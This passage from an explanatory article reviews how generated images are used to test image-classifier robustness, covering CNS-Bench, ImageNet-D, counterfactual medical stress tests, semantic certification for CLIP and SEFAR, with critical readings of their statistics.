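The CLIP-only filter moves the score further from the true value than using no filter. Dünkel and colleagues saw the same pattern with ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell too little on pictures that passed the CLIP-only filter and too much on unfiltered ones. The four-score filter gave a curve close to the one for the human labels.

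The four-score filter may still inflate some models' results. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained networks out of it to avoid bias, but they also used the benchmark to test classifiers built on CLIP and DINOv2. The filter removes pictures whose CLIP or DINOv2 features have drifted, which are the pictures these classifiers are most likely to get wrong. Both families did very well on the benchmark. They may really be more robust, since they learned from far more varied pictures than ImageNet contains, but a test on pictures filtered by people would be fairer to the other classifiers.

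The finished benchmark has 192,168 of the 420,000 images generated. People checked 300 of them and found three out-of-class images. That is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If all the out-of-class images were at the highest strength, which accounts for a sixth of the benchmark, they would make up about 6% of the images at that strength.

### Rankings that change with severity

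The table shows accuracy on CNS-Bench for five of the more than 40 classifiers, averaged over the 14 nuisance factors.

| Classifier | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2 | Strength 2.5 | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 89% | 85% | 80% | 72% | 85% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% | 89% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% | 87% |
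| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% | 86% |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 86% | 90% |

CLIP ranks last of the five on unshifted pictures and second at the highest strength. Its overall average is three points below ConvNeXt's, but it outperforms ConvNeXt from strength 2 upwards. The average would therefore mislead someone choosing a classifier for a place with heavy snow, although any bias in the filter could also affect CLIP's lead.

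Rankings also changed with the strength of a single factor. Under the painting style, an ordinary vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other designs at low strengths and more at high ones, while under the cartoon style the order stayed the same. Dünkel and colleagues treat two classifiers as different when their one-standard-error intervals don't overlap. This rule is looser than the usual 95% confidence standard, so some of the smaller rank changes may be due to chance.

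### ImageNet-D: pictures that four models got wrong

An earlier benchmark, *ImageNet-D* (2024), shows how much selection can change a score. Zhang, Pan and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to combine 113 object classes with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, using prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field". One version of CLIP correctly classified 94% to 96% of the resulting pictures, compared with 75% of ImageNet photographs.

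The researchers then kept only the pictures that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. People removed any that did not show the intended object, which left 4,835 pictures. On these, a fourth version of CLIP scored 21.9% and ResNet-101 scored 12.6%.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the four-model selection to ImageNet photographs, which makes a useful control.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs that all four models got wrong | ImageNet-D |
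|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that generated pictures are about as good as photographs for finding mistakes that models share. But selection alone lowered the scores on photographs even more than on generated pictures, so a low score on ImageNet-D doesn't show that unusual backgrounds or materials are hard for a model. Models may have scored lowest on the selected photographs partly because ImageNet's mislabelled pictures tend to be among those that every model gets "wrong".

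The scores in different rows aren't comparable either. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer questions about pictures, had to choose between the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP found most likely. Guessing would score 50%, and LLaVA did no better.

Another experiment suggests that the generated pictures are difficult partly because they are unfamiliar. A ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9% after further training on generated pictures that the four models had classified correctly, but only to 10.4% after further training on ImageNet photographs. The network trained on generated pictures may have learned to handle odd combinations of objects and surroundings, or it may have adapted to Stable Diffusion's pictures. Its accuracy on ObjectNet's real photographs also rose, from 21.5% to 26.1%, so it didn't learn only the generator's quirks.

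### Comparing generated tests with real shifts

A classifier's accuracy on realistic, correctly labeled generated pictures of snow can still differ from its accuracy in real snow. The strongest available check is to test the same classifiers on generated pictures and photographs of snow and compare the results. Any flaw in the generated pictures that changes the results should show up as a disagreement, even if nobody thought to measure it, whereas an FID or a user study can detect only the kinds of flaw it was designed for.

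Dünkel and colleagues tried this with OOD-CV, a collection of photographs that includes objects in bad weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs. It classified about 95% of the generated pictures correctly up to strength 1.5 and fewer at higher strengths, but its accuracy never fell as low as on the real photographs, where it was 70.3% in snow, 66.2% in rain and 62.5% in fog. The researchers attribute the gap to other problems in the photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. The generated weather could also be too mild. Photographs of similar quality taken in clear weather would help to separate the two explanations. Fog reduced accuracy the most in both tests, but OOD-CV has only 24 foggy photographs, too few to confirm that fog is the hardest condition.

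*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, May 2026) made a more thorough comparison, testing whether generated medical images could predict how a classifier's performance changes when a hospital uses a different scanner or sees different patients. The generator encodes a patient's image, changes one recorded attribute, such as the scanner, and decodes the image with everything else in the code unchanged. The resulting counterfactual image is an estimate of what the other scanner would have produced for the same patient.

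The researchers used two public collections, chest X-rays from PadChest and mammograms from EMBED. The classifiers had to detect pneumonia in the X-rays and sort the mammograms into four categories of breast density. The researchers trained three kinds of network, three times each, on images from one scanner or one recorded sex, and tested them on images from the other scanner or sex. They matched the real test groups to the original ones by diagnosis and age for the X-rays and by density for the mammograms, so that a different mix of cases couldn't explain a change in performance. For comparison, they applied five simple changes to the original images: gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

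The table shows how well the predicted changes in performance correlated with the real ones, and how often the counterfactual test correctly predicted whether performance would rise or fall.

| Real shift | Correlation, counterfactual images | Correlation, best simple change | Direction correct, counterfactual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Chest X-rays, recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
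| Chest X-rays, both | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammograms, scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

For chest X-rays, this is strong evidence that the generated test was more informative than the simple tests. The counterfactual test correctly predicted that performance would improve on images from one of the two scanners. The results for mammograms are less convincing. The counterfactual test's average error was much smaller than the simple tests' error for one of three scanners, about the same for another and slightly larger for the third. It also underestimated how much performance fell.

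The correlations don't show that the test can pick the best classifier for a new scanner. The scanner experiment on chest X-rays pooled nine classifiers whose performance tended to fall with nine whose performance tended to rise, so a test that predicted only the direction of the change would already correlate well. Of the 153 pairs among these 18 classifiers, 81 contain one from each group. A test that ordered all 81 correctly and the rest at random would have an average Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, of 81/153, or 0.53. The measured value was 0.49. In this experiment, the counterfactual images predicted which change of scanner would lower performance, but there is little sign that they predicted which classifiers would lose the most.

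The generator also had an advantage over the simple changes because it had learned from the target scanner's images, though not from their diagnoses. The simple changes each had one fixed strength and used no information about that scanner. A fairer comparison would adjust brightness and contrast to match the target scanner's images. The generator suits a hospital that has many images from a new scanner but few confirmed diagnoses. It can't help with a scanner that hasn't produced any images yet, and good agreement for scanners doesn't validate generated images of other conditions, such as sandstorms.

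### Certifying a change described in words

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026), by Yang, Montague and colleagues, offers a test that needs no generated pictures. It applies to CLIP-style models, which represent pictures and captions as vectors of length 1 and choose the class whose caption vector is closest to the picture's.

Suppose the model recognises a photograph of gyoza, and an evaluator wants to know whether it still would if the dumplings were more triangular. The captions "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza" give two vectors, which define a plane. The method splits the picture's vector into a part of length r in that plane and a remainder z⊥, then rotates only the part in the plane:

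z(φ) = r(cos φ · e₁ + sin φ · e₂) + z⊥

Here e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, and a larger angle φ means "more triangular". The difference between the model's scores for two classes then has the form A cos φ + B sin φ + C, so the angles at which its answer changes can be computed exactly. If the score for "gyoza" minus the score for "samosa" is 0.03 cos φ − 0.04 sin φ, the difference reaches zero at about 37°. In one of the paper's examples, the answer stays "gyoza" for 77% of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa".

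The guarantee covers this path of vectors, not pictures of triangular gyoza. A real picture's vector may lie off the path, so Yang and colleagues add a margin for misalignment, δ. The classification is guaranteed for every vector within δ of the path if the chosen class's score exceeds each rival's by more than δ times the distance between the two classes' caption vectors.

The evaluator has to choose δ, which by the paper's definition must be at least the distance between the vectors of any matching picture and caption. A matching pair in CLIP typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.3, which means a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.3), or about 1.2. But the preference between two classes can't exceed the distance between their caption vectors, so the condition can't hold for any δ of 1 or more. A useful guarantee therefore needs a smaller δ, which the evaluator would have to justify by measuring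 how far the vectors of real altered pictures lie from the path.

Yang and colleagues checked the paths against series of generated pictures that changed gradually. They separated in-domain variations, which occur in the dataset under test, from out-of-distribution variations, which don't. For example, a flower colour is in-domain if any flower in the dataset has it. For each path, they measured the share over which the model's answer stayed the same, then compared it with the same measure for the generated series. When a picture specified the target colour, the two shares differed by an average of 2.3 percentage points for in-domain flower colours and 7.5 points for out-of-distribution ones. "Out-of-distribution" here is relative to the flower dataset, and CLIP's training pictures from the web may include many flowers in those colours.

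They also explain that fully controlled edits remain hard to make because an edit has to keep the object's class and avoid artefacts, and the generators they tried often failed at one or the other. Specialised generators produced unrealistic pictures of objects they hadn't been trained on, and an instruction-based editor left visible flaws or changed the object's identity. They switched to newer multimodal models but still had to discard bad results.

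Photographs were no easier to control. The researchers used CLIP to help order photographs by properties such as colour, but neighbouring photographs also differed in other ways, and CLIP was the model under test. Many comparisons with photographs showed a difference of 0.0%. Yang and colleagues note that this can happen when the model's output never changes along the series, so a 0.0% difference is little evidence that the method finds the right turning point.

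### SEFAR: edits that must keep a requirement intact

*SEFAR* (August 2026), by Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, tests driving and rover models against written requirements instead of labels. One requirement is that a car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. An editing program may change the other vehicle's colour or the scenery, but that vehicle has to stay where it is. If it moves, the requirement no longer applies, much as a label can stop fitting an edited photograph.

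Mozumder and colleagues started from 100 images on which the model behaved correctly and made ten edits of each image for every property they tested. Automatic checks found that the requirement still applied to 93.4% of the edited images, and the model broke it on 16.3%. If these averages cover the same images and every invalid image was among the failures, the failure rate on valid images would still be about 10%. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers looked through some of the rejected images and concluded that the checks had rejected valid ones.

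Painting the vehicle ahead green caused failures on 39.7% of images, while turning it into a truck caused failures on 10.5%. Making both changes caused failures on 25.5%, fewer than the colour change alone, so combining two harmful changes doesn't always increase the failure rate.

New backgrounds gave the most extreme results. The model failed on 63.7% of images when it was supposed to accelerate at a green light, but never when it was supposed to hold back behind another vehicle. It may depend on familiar scenery to recognise a clear road. Or it may stop accelerating whenever an image looks strange, which would break the first requirement and satisfy the second. An unedited control would help show which explanation is right.
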